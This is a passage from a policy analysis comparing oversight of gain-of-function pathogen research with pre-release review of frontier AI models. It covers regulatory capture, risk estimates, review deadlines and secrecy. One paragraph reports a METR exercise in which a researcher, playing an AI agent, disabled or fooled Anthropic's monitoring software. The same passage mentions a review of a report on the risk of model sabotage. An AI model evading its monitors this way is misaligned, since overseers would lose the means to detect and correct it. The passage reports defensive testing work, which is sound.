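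Patterson replied on April 25 that "there was no 'right answer'" toward which NIH had tried to steer the board (660 CityNews, 2012). She wrote that the board's task had been to judge revised papers and new data, not to reconsider its advice on the old versions. She also said that staff had sent members a draft agenda on March 21 and had found no comments from Osterholm. She added that officials from the Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented surveillance work, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough. These points come from CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

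Patterson also mentioned that the December advice had depended on a secure way to give the missing details to scientists and officials who needed them, and that participants in later discussions had concluded that nobody could set one up quickly, if at all. So by March, withholding the details from the public would probably have meant also withholding them from health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks. A member could reasonably have changed sides for that reason alone.

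The record does not show capture. The board first decided against the researchers, then reversed itself after the papers, the data and the practical options had all changed. Even its sharpest critic accepted the reversal on Kawaoka's paper.

The choice of speakers is harder to defend. Patterson replied that the board's members were impartial experts, but that does not explain why the outside specialists on copying the experiments all had a stake in the answer. The draft agenda did not fix the problem, since members had about a week to notice who was missing. The board's conflict rules would not have caught it either. As NSABB (2023) describes them, members with an interest in a matter are asked to leave the meeting, but the rules do not cover invited speakers.

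Osterholm thought the organizers wanted to get the government out of a difficult position. If so, the bias came from the agency that had funded the research and ran the board's meetings. Separate staff could have chosen the speakers, and a few virologists with no plans for similar work could have examined the factual dispute over Fouchier's virus.

### Other evidence from the pathogen reviews

The four referrals under P3CO could reflect either careful screening or an institute protecting its own grants. In 2023 the NSABB raised concerns about how few projects NIH sent for closer scrutiny, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*.

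The HHS group that reviewed the referrals showed more independence, since it rejected the pandemic-pathogen parts of both new proposals. Its members also had a wider range of expertise than a panel of virologists would. Wolinetz described them as government experts in infectious disease, security, public health, biosafety, policy and communications, and considered the process appropriately rigorous. However, Wolinetz had helped to run the system, and two proposals are very few to judge by.

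Bias can therefore affect one step of a review and not the next, and even a strict review group cannot correct bias in what gets referred to it. Outsiders also had difficulty assessing the group's expertise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS tell researchers, Congress and the public who took part in its reviews and what expertise they had.

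### Political control at NIH in 2025

After Executive Order 14292 suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, NIH had to decide which grants the order covered. The director's office asked NIAID to identify projects that might qualify. Staff made a list, then removed the projects they judged not to meet the definition.

NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled the staff and ordered the full list submitted for a temporary pause. In a public statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment". Final decisions were to follow under White House policy.

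Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards. It also cited a letter from Memoli to the White House, obtained by *Science*, that listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Memoli's decision has a reasonable defense. NIAID's staff were judging their own institute's grants, the same conflict of interest that had made people distrust P3CO. A short pause while someone else checked the list would have protected the public with modest disruption to research. Memoli is also an infectious-disease scientist, so this was not simply a politician overruling experts.

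On the other hand, the staff knew the experiments, and deciding whether a project meets a definition is ordinary review work. Pausing everything that might qualify was bound to catch harmless projects. The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many of the affected researchers, led a letter objecting that NIH had ignored existing safety reviews and expertise (ASM). The pause has also lasted more than a year.

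The wider changes at NIH make political control a more serious worry. Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders* reported that eight of NIAID's top ten officials had been forced out since January 2025. Staff scientists told reporters that political appointees had in some cases replaced career scientists in making scientific decisions (Good Morning America). Officials who have seen their superiors lose their jobs may hesitate to say that a project is safe.

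An elected government is entitled to adopt a stricter policy than its scientists would like, so one override does not prove capture. The evidence would be much stronger if leaders repeatedly changed individual decisions without applying the published criteria, or if the changes followed an institution's political standing. To check for these patterns, outsiders would need both versions of the NIAID list and a reason for each project that leaders restored to it. A review body can make such checks possible by letting officials overrule it only in writing, one case at a time, with the reasons on record.

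### Who influences the AI reviewers

Large developers saw the rules for government testing of AI models before almost anyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the August framework, according to The Next Web, and a White House official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. The White House later previewed the finished version for a selected group that excluded most smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, asked for the framework to be published. They warned that secrecy could entrench the biggest companies (The Next Web, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

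Asking developers for comments is sensible, because they know how long a test takes and what access it requires. Under Stigler's theory, one would expect the three companies to have used the chance to burden their rivals. The little that is known about the text does not fit that expectation well, because the framework is voluntary and reportedly exempts open models, which helps many of the developers who were left out of the preview. The three companies still got an early look at rules that others have to guess at.

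Outsiders cannot tell whether the comments changed the text, because the draft, the comments and the final version are all unpublished. US agencies normally publish a proposed regulation, accept comments from anyone and explain their response. The White House did not have to do this for a voluntary framework, but it could publish the companies' comments with any sensitive test details removed.

AI evaluators come from a small community, and critics suspect them of two opposite biases. Many used to work for the developers and depend on them for access, which could make them lenient. Critics have attacked others for close ties to effective altruism, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger. That shared outlook could lead evaluators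 to exaggerate risks, just as a shared background in virology could lead reviewers of gain-of-function research to play them down.

Such ties are a reason to check an evaluator's work, but they do not show that the work is wrong. AI reviewers have an advantage over the NSABB because a team with different views can run the same tests on the same model. The results will not settle every dispute, since people can agree on what a model did and disagree about whether that behavior is acceptable.

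Reviewers may depend more on developers for information as models improve. Brundage (2026), in a proposal for independent auditing, argued that people outside the leading companies cannot reliably check those companies' claims about safety and security. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor whose own tests are out of date has to rely more on the developer's tests and explanations.

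**Government testers.** CAISI, whose leaders reportedly now answer informally to a White House office, is more exposed to political control than to industry money. Britain's AI Security Institute offers some protection because the White House cannot tell it what to find. But the US government could weaken that protection by asking developers to let American agencies test each model first. If the launch date stayed the same, the British testers would have less time, and they might have to start after the developer had resolved any concerns with the US government.

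### Examiners stationed inside companies

Reviewers who work inside a company do not have to rely on what it sends them. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests AI models, welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

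OpenAI's pilot program suggests that the warning was justified. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the program appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI decides how much the evaluators see, so this arrangement reduces their dependence on the company only as far as the company allows.

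*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the British research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for evaluators to escalate serious concerns. Regular reports would help reveal a gradual loss of evaluators' independence, because readers could see whether criticisms had faded while the problems remained.

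*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned November proposal, calls instead for a dedicated team of federal employees to serve as examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would check safeguards during development. They would use a published scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, that federal agencies would draw up within six months.

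The proposal is modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons production. Federal examiners would not need a company's permission to stay, and they would see problems that a test of the finished model might miss. The proposal limits them to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions, which should make political misuse harder. But an administration could still use them to pressure a company, because they would be government employees working on site.

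Reviewers can also grow too close to the companies they oversee, as happened in bank supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that staff were reluctant to speak up. People who work beside a company's employees every day need their cooperation, come to see problems as they do, and may want a job there later.

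The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits an inspector to seven years at one plant. Examiners at AI companies should probably move much sooner, since most of today's frontier models have existed for less than seven years. To further protect against capture, resident examiners could gather the facts and a separate team, with no daily contact with the company, could decide what to do about them.

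### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Most of the usual safeguards against capture are plausible but untested in these fields. The best evidence comes from the pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat, India, although it tested several changes together.

| Safeguard | Main route it blocks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Second team repeats the review | Material reward, shared outlook | Part of the Gujarat package that cut false reports by about 80 percent |
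| Rotation | Shared outlook, material reward | Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant before the reform, and false reports were still common |
| Members from outside the field | Shared outlook | The NSABB has had them; no measured effect |
| Published dissents | Dependence on information, political control | The NSABB published the minority's reasons in 2012; no measured effect |
| Fixed terms | Political control | No test in pathogen or AI review |
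| Statistics on referrals and refusals | Helps outsiders detect all four | P3CO's figures were too incomplete to use |

A second team should repeat the review for cases chosen at random, without knowing what the first team concluded. Otherwise it may go along with its colleagues to avoid a quarrel. For pathogen proposals, this means paying two sets of scarce experts to read the same documents. For AI releases, the second team can limit the cost by repeating only the tests that mattered most to the decision. A second team drawn from the same small community can share the first team's blind spots, so at least some of its members should come from elsewhere.

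Regularly rotating reviewers weakens personal ties, but Gujarat's experience shows that it does little if the next auditor also needs to please the company. Rotation also wastes knowledge, especially when a reviewer has spent months learning how one developer's systems work. Moving only one or two reviewers at a time would preserve some of it.

A Think Global Health essay argues for including people from outside science in reviews, because decisions about risky research also depend on ethics, national security and how much risk the public will accept. Ehrlich's dissent on the H5N1 paper shows that a judge can act independently on a technical board, although one vote cannot show that outsiders make better decisions. The same essay warns against shutting scientists out. Scientists raised the alarm about mirror organisms, and policymakers would otherwise have learned of the danger later. Outsiders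 are most useful if they can call their own expert witnesses, since otherwise they depend on the specialists they are supposed to balance.

The NSABB's published minority view showed that members disagreed partly over a factual question about Fouchier's virus, which the 12-to-6 count alone would not have revealed. Wolinetz's warning about minority rule is a good reason to publish the majority's answer alongside the dissent, but not to suppress the dissent. Reviewers who fear harassment or dismissal may want to withhold their names, and a body can publish the arguments without attaching a name to each vote.

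A fixed term of several years protects reviewers only if officials cannot dismiss them early without a good reason. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect the heads of federal agencies from dismissal by the president, so a fixed term may give less security than it seems to. Protection from dismissal also makes it harder to remove a reviewer whom industry has already won over.

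A review body should publish how many cases it screened, referred, approved, changed and refused, how many applicants withdrew, and how often officials overruled it. Withdrawals matter because a strict body may refuse few cases if applicants withdraw their worst proposals before it decides.

Approval rates reveal little when a body has decided only a few cases. Suppose an impartial body would refuse one case in five. The chance that it would approve all of its first *n* cases is 0.8^n, which is 41 percent for four cases, 11 percent for ten and 4 percent for fourteen. An unbroken run of approvals is therefore weak evidence of capture until the body has decided about a dozen cases, which could take many months because only a few developers release frontier models. Repeating the tests on a single model can expose a lenient reviewer much sooner.

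## Weighing risks and benefits within a deadline

Reviewers with no conflicts of interest still have to decide whether a project's benefits justify its risks. They usually work from someone else's estimates, and they have limited time to check them.

### The eight P3CO criteria

The HHS review group judged each proposal against eight criteria, which GAO listed in its 2023 audit. Most of these criteria have a close equivalent for an AI release.

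| P3CO criterion | Equivalent question for an AI release |
|---|---|
| 1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound | Have outsiders confirmed that the developer's tests are sound? |
| 2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic | Could the model add to a credible and severe threat? |
| 3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks | The same |
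| 4. No feasible, equally effective method carries less risk | Would a limited release bring most of the benefit? |
| 5. The researcher and institution can work safely and respond quickly to accidents and breaches | Can the developer protect the weights, monitor use and withdraw the model? |
| 6. The researchers will communicate their results responsibly | Will the developer share its findings without teaching misuse? |
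| 7. The type of funding allows oversight throughout the project | Can reviewers attach conditions and keep checking after release? |
| 8. The research is ethically justifiable | The same |

Only the third criterion requires reviewers to weigh risks against benefits, and it provides no scale for comparing them. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about an experiment and still disagree about whether learning how bird flu adapts to mammals justifies a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic. HHS officials told GAO that the group assessed each proposal against every criterion. To judge whether an institution could work safely, for example, it looked at the institution's record of following biosafety rules. HHS did not publish how good that record had to be.

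The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 has no such list and leaves the ITPRB to write its own criteria. Its opening says that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks. But a footnote to the definition of DGOF research says that reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the potential harm. Part of the weighing is therefore now done in deciding whether a project belongs in the banned category.

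### The four reviews

The group reviewed four projects under P3CO, and ASPR has published the outcomes.

| Project | Referred | Group's finding | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| How H7N9 bird flu could evolve to spread through the air | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019, with the changes as conditions |
| Transmissibility of bird-flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | The same; support ended in August 2020 |
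| Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | 2019 | ePPP parts unacceptable as proposed | Funded only the other parts, until March 2021 |
| Undisclosed | 2024 | ePPP parts unacceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

For the first two projects, the group recommended changes that would raise the benefits and lower the risks. It also found that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well.

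GAO gave a different account of the 2019 case in 2023. It reported that the group had found the proposal acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the methods changed to ones that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. If that is right, NIH funded a safer project than the reviewers had required, and the 2024 case is the group's only clear refusal. Neither agency has published the group's reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

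### Two estimates of the same risk

Under P3CO, the applicant and its institution wrote the risk-benefit analysis that the group relied on, and the 2026 policy keeps this arrangement. Applicants and their institutions know the laboratory best, but they also want the project to go ahead. A dispute over the ferret experiments shows how much an estimate can depend on who makes it.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the funding pause and offered an illustrative calculation. They started with four infections among workers in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest level of containment. The infections occurred over 2,044 laboratory-years of work with select agents, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.

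They then multiplied this by the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, which simple models put between 5 and 60 percent. A simulation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) had suggested 10 to 20 percent. The result was a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year of work in one laboratory.

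That arithmetic is correct, but the article's death toll appears to contain a misprint. If a pandemic infected 24 to 38 percent of seven billion people and killed 1 to 60 percent of those infected, as the article assumes, it would cause between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths, but the article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure was probably meant to be 20 million, because that matches the article's minimum expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis, quotes a summary that repeats both figures without comment.

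Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same infection reports but adjusted them for the precautions at the Erasmus laboratory. He estimated less than one worker infection per million years, and less than one infection that spread to someone else per 33 billion years. People sometimes quote the second figure as if it were the chance of any laboratory infection.

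For a single laboratory, the two estimates of an escape differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table shows where that factor comes from and lists the objections to each step from *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015).

| Step in Fouchier's estimate | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections (none reported), per worker, for ten workers | 14 | Zero reports do not prove a low rate, and many approved workers spend little time in the laboratory |
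| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinate workers | 3 | Many workers in the original data already had this protection |
| Give antiviral drugs after a known exposure | 5 | The same |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, and only if someone detects the infection in time |
| Quarantine exposed workers | 100 | No data support the number, and it also depends on detection |
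| The virus spreads less well in people than a pandemic strain | 2 | The experiments were supposed to reveal danger to people |

Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) together lower Fouchier's estimate of the escape risk by a factor of 100,000. Without them, his estimate would be one escape in 330,000 years. He acknowledged that nobody knew how much the laboratory's equipment and training reduced the risk. He based the quarantine figure on a quarantined worker meeting at most one person instead of about 100, but this assumed that the laboratory would notice every exposure.

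Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but one unnoticed infection would defeat several at once. Suppose one infected worker in 100 went unnoticed, and so received no drugs and did not quarantine. If vaccination did little to reduce shedding, the two 100-fold reductions would together cut the risk by a factor of about 100, not 10,000. In three recent CDC incidents, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly thought it was harmless, so safeguards in the original laboratory could not protect people elsewhere.

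Fouchier was right that the first estimate ignored precautions that many laboratories lacked, and that none of the infections in the data involved a virus. Merler and colleagues noted that none of the 11 infections reported across all containment levels had spread to another person. But if the true rate of viral infections were 0.15 percent per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing none in 2,044 laboratory-years would still be about 5 percent. The data therefore cannot rule out a rate close to the original 0.2 percent. The risk at Erasmus was probably below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but nobody had evidence that it was millions of times lower.

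Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected that Fouchier assumed ferret-adapted viruses are often harmless to people when he assessed the experiments' risks, but not when he assessed their benefits. If the assumption is right, the experiments are safer, but the mutations they identify are also less useful as warnings. For example, if three in four such strains were harmless to people, the pandemic risk would fall to a quarter of the estimate, but health officials who relied on those mutations would be tracking a harmless virus three times out of four.

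Small risks at individual laboratories also add up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories working in 2017 on bird-flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would together have a 1.4 to 13 percent chance of causing a pandemic within ten years. A body that reviews one proposal at a time could approve every proposal without considering their combined risk.

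### What the Gryphon assessment settled

During the funding pause, NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, $1.1 million to assess the benefits of gain-of-function research and its risks from accidents and deliberate misuse. The assessment was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the NSABB that Gryphon's eight-month study compared the risk of research on a modified virus with the risk of research on the unmodified one. This comparison avoids part of the earlier dispute over probabilities, which Gryphon did not try to settle. If workers are equally likely to infect themselves with either virus, that likelihood cancels out.

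The comparison still depends on the choice of unmodified virus. In February 2016, Casagrande was discussing with the National Academies whether to use the influenza strain that caused the 1918 pandemic. A modified virus will look much less alarming compared with that strain than with an ordinary seasonal one.

The NSABB drew on the study in a draft report (NSABB, 2016) and concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks large enough to need additional review. The study did not settle how likely an accident was or how much benefit would justify a given risk.

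*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nonetheless later cited an absolute estimate from the study, a 0.002 to 0.1 percent annual chance of an accidental pandemic from this research in the United States. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom. The estimate covers the whole country, so it is not directly comparable with either estimate for a single laboratory.

Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's report before the NSABB discussed it. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents because Klotz had less than a month to comment. A review body that commissions a thousand-page study needs to allow time, and preferably money, for someone to challenge it.

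Applicants should supply the facts that only they know, such as their equipment, staff training and accident history. Someone with no stake in the project should choose the accident rates and calculate the risk, as Lipsitch and Inglesby recommended. Reviewers can then repeat the calculation, assuming that each doubtful safeguard has no effect. In Fouchier's case, this would have taken a few minutes and shown that three assumptions made the estimated risk 100,000 times smaller.

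An assessment like Gryphon's is too expensive to repeat for every grant, but one study can supply accident rates for a whole class of experiments. Someone must still judge whether the benefits justify the risks. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) proposed that high-level officials sign off on approvals, which would make a named person answerable for that judgment.

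### Risk reports written by AI developers

Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its own models, much as a pathogen researcher writes the risk analysis for a grant. METR has checked several. In March 2026, it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic shared an unredacted text, and METR examined both the original and a revised version.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI could automate AI research, which could speed up progress so much that safeguards fall behind. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey about how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, broad questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The report's argument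 also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

These criticisms remained in METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), which allowed for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. That review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Mythos, a more capable model that Anthropic had announced in April, before the review was finished.

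In its next report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator thezvi welcomed the amount of new and sometimes alarming information in the report's 186 pages, assuming that Anthropic had not left out the worst, which only someone with access to internal evidence can check.

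METR has since gone beyond reviewing Anthropic's arguments and published its own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The two estimates measure different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared how fast models have improved recently with how fast they improved before. One can double without the other doubling. The developer and the reviewer should agree on a measure before either makes an estimate, or they may repeat the confusion between risk per worker and risk per laboratory.

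### Direct tests and countable benefits

Reviewing a report can expose a weak argument, but testing the model can reveal a problem that the developer did not know about. METR has tested some OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025) and, later, GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR has also tested a developer's safeguards. For several weeks, one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and played an AI agent trying to evade the company's monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat. Fouchier's critics had no comparable way to test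 whether his tenfold safety factor was realistic.

Such a test can show that a model or a person can get past a safeguard, but not how often someone will try or how much harm would follow. Reviewers still have to estimate both, and they should give each estimate as a range and name the assumptions that affect it most.

Benefits need as much scrutiny as risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that reviewers should compare a risky experiment with other uses of the same money, because safer flu research can also bring unexpected discoveries. For an AI release, the alternative is usually an existing model, a more limited release, or the same model released a month later. Reviewers should count only the improvement over that alternative as a benefit.

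Reviewers can measure some improvements directly, for example by comparing how many software flaws the new model and its predecessor help defenders fix. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the June executive order sets up a voluntary clearinghouse to confirm flaws and distribute repairs. Its records could provide real figures. Predicted benefits, such as transforming medicine, are much harder to measure. A developer's revenue is some evidence that customers value a model, but it does not account for harm to anyone else.

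### Deadlines and workload

The ITPRB has 90 days for an ordinary case and 30 for an expedited one. The government has up to 30 days with an AI model under Executive Order 14409. The order's earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR.

The ITPRB aims to reach a recommendation within 90 days, and the agency waits for that recommendation before funding the work. The AI order instead limits early access to 30 days, after which the developer can go ahead with the release even if the testers have not finished.

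METR's sabotage review gives a rough idea of how much reviewers can do in a month. It came out 29 days after the date of the first version that METR examined, and it covered one kind of risk from one model. A full review before release would need several teams working at once.

To estimate the workload, multiply the number of cases that arrive each year by the fraction of a year that each one takes:

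**Open reviews = arrivals per year × days per review ÷ 365**

The table applies this formula to AI releases. Its arrival figures are only illustrations, because nobody outside the government can count the models covered in 2026. The capability threshold is classified and the August framework is unpublished.

| Releases reviewed per year | 14-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
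| 10 | 0.4 open | 0.8 open | 2.5 open |
| 20 | 0.8 open | 1.6 open | 4.9 open |
| 40 | 1.5 open | 3.3 open | 9.9 open |

A shorter deadline reduces the number of reviews open at once but not the amount of work. If each review takes 300 staff-days, a 90-day review needs about five people and a 30-day review needs 14. In both cases, 40 releases a year would keep about 46 people busy full time, before allowing for holidays or sickness. If officials shorten the window without hiring anyone, the reviewers have to do fewer tests.

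Some periods would also be busier than the averages suggest. If 40 releases a year came at random times and each had a 30-day review window, six or more reviews would be open about 12 percent of the time. Real releases would probably bunch more than that, because developers often respond to one another's launches. Without spare staff, models that arrive in busy months would get weaker reviews.

The pathogen body may start with a backlog. If all of the roughly 40 projects reportedly suspended in 2025 arrived on its first day, and it could review ten at a time, with each batch taking 90 days, it would need almost a year to clear them. The two older bird-flu projects waited from the 2014 pause until 2019, though the pause caused most of that delay.

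A deadline rule should specify what happens when the deadline expires. Automatic approval encourages applicants to send information late, while automatic refusal lets reviewers block a project by doing nothing. The clock should start only when the application is complete, and pause while the applicant owes an answer. If the reviewers still need more time, they could get one fixed-length extension by giving written reasons.

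### Expedited reviews

An emergency can justify a faster review. If a new virus is spreading, a three-month delay to an experiment that would guide treatment may kill more people than the experiment would endanger. Under the 2026 policy, the head of a funding agency or their representative may request a 30-day review after consulting OSTP's director and the president's national security adviser. The research must either be critical to national security or be both a direct result of a declared public health or agricultural emergency and necessary for the response.

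The request is also allowed only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. That is the main question in the review, so an agency that wants the work done answers it before the reviewers do. Anyone can check whether the government has declared an emergency, but the policy does not define "critical to national security", and some of the evidence that the work meets that description may be secret.

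In AI, developers could use that ground for almost any advanced model by arguing that a delay would help China. They could also create urgency by announcing a launch date before they submit the model. An official outside the agency or company making the request should therefore decide whether a case qualifies. A yearly limit on expedited cases, with an exception for declared emergencies, would discourage routine use.

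Expedited reviews can also delay ordinary ones. In the staffing example, an expedited review needs nine more people than a 90-day review, which is roughly the staff of two ordinary reviews. A review body that expects emergencies should keep some staff in reserve.

The developer of a hosted AI model can meet an urgent need before the full review ends by giving access in stages. A few trusted partners could start using the model to repair software flaws after 30 days while testers finish their work. A laboratory cannot create a dangerous virus in stages like this, so an expedited pathogen review should cover only the experiments the emergency requires.

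## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

Every review body has to keep some details secret because they could help someone cause the harm that reviewers are trying to prevent. But if a body publishes nothing about who decided, on what grounds and with what result, outsiders cannot tell whether its review was careful. Secrecy is the best-documented failure of P3CO because federal auditors encountered it themselves.

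### How the first approvals became public

The government spent more than three years consulting scientists and the public about whether work like the two paused bird-flu projects should go ahead. HHS then approved both projects in private in 2018, its first decisions under the new system, and did not announce them. The public found out in February 2019, when the journalist Jocelyn Kaiser reported the approvals in *Science*.

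Inglesby and Lipsitch objected in a *Washington Post* opinion article later that month. They doubted that anyone should do these experiments, but their objection to the secrecy would have held even if the decision was right. Because the deliberations were closed, nobody outside could see how the reviewers had weighed the risk of a pandemic. Inglesby and Lipsitch called again for a more open process in their 2020 proposals for changing the policy. Grant review is usually confidential, but a poor decision on an ordinary grant mostly wastes money. An escaped flu virus could kill people in countries that had no part in the decision, which is a good reason not to copy that confidentiality.

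In its 2023 audit, GAO counted transparency among five elements of effective oversight. It had previously applied these elements to fields such as nuclear safety, where accidents are rare but severe. HHS fell short on transparency because it did not publish the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied their eight published criteria. Under HHS's internal procedures, the chair selected the reviewers and a senior official confirmed them, but the procedures did not make clear what the chair should look for, or how HHS appointed the chair and for how long.

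In its report, GAO said only that this secrecy kept it from judging whether the group had enough expertise. U.S. Right to Know quotes GAO's Mary Denigan-Macauley as saying that the auditors had asked several times for the members' names, which they did not get. The group's chair, Chris Hassell, at first withheld the names from the congressional committee overseeing HHS too, then gave it some of them in confidence.

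NIH's ordinary peer review is much more open than the process used to review proposals to make pandemic viruses more dangerous. NIH publishes how it selects reviewers, how they should score proposals and what can happen to people who break the rules.

### GAO's recommendations and what HHS did

GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS fill both gaps with non-sensitive information, but did not ask it to publish names. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not acted. HHS and other departments usually followed GAO's recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research, having carried out all but nine of the 58 made over the previous decade.

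In its 2026 audit, GAO went further and recommended that HHS publish and regularly update the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the total number of higher-risk projects it supports. Most of this information already exists. HHS agencies report on dual-use projects to the president's homeland security adviser, and their December 2024 report included the risks they had found and the measures taken to reduce them. FDA officials told GAO that they did not publish such information because nothing required them to.

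Officials at ASPR and CDC supported releasing more information, including how many proposals agencies had turned down because of risk. The Federal Select Agent Program already publishes an annual count of the restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and denied.

HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed with this recommendation. It replied that once a new policy had replaced the 2024 one, it would ensure "public transparency" about the scope of the research and the steps taken to reduce risk. The new policy came out in July 2026, but HHS does not appear to have published the figures since.

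### What each reason for secrecy covers

HHS and NIH officials gave GAO three reasons for keeping P3CO reviews private, and CDC officials raised a fourth in the later audit. All four are serious, but each justifies withholding a different kind of information.

**Threats to staff.** Officials told GAO that agency staff had faced threats to their safety because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research. According to U.S. Right to Know, HHS did not show GAO the threats, though Denigan-Macauley pointed out that Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, had testified to receiving death threats. A reviewer who fears for their family may resign, or vote for whatever will cause the least anger. This justifies withholding names, and perhaps job titles that would identify someone, but not the fields that members come from. The chair told GAO that the members were HHS officials with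 suitable expertise, and CDC confirmed that the Select Agent Program took part, both without naming anyone.

**Confidential proposals.** A grant proposal contains unpublished ideas that a rival could copy, and HHS did not want to compromise applicants' intellectual property before they had funding. Most of this concern ends when the money is awarded, and HHS describes a project publicly once the funder decides to support it. The concern lasts longer for a refused project, which may explain why HHS has never described the proposal it reviewed in 2024. Even for a refused project, HHS could name the type of pathogen and the main reason for the refusal.

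NIH officials said that confidentiality lets reviewers criticize proposals frankly. Reviewers in a small field have reason to worry about being named, because the applicant may be judging their proposals next year. That justifies keeping secret who made which remark, but the group can still publish its final reasons. In 2012, the NSABB published the arguments on both sides of its H5N1 vote without attaching names to them.

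CDC officials told GAO that agencies should consider security risks and proprietary or private information before publishing. Someone planning an attack could use a method for making a virus more transmissible or a laboratory's security plan, but not a count of refusals.

| Reason | Names | Criteria and how reviewers apply them | Outcomes | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to staff | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
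| Confidential proposals | Applicants' names, before a decision | Not covered | Partly, for refused projects | Covered |
| Candid discussion | Who made each remark | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Help to an attacker | Rarely | Only exact tests and cutoffs | Only if the result reveals a weakness | Covered |

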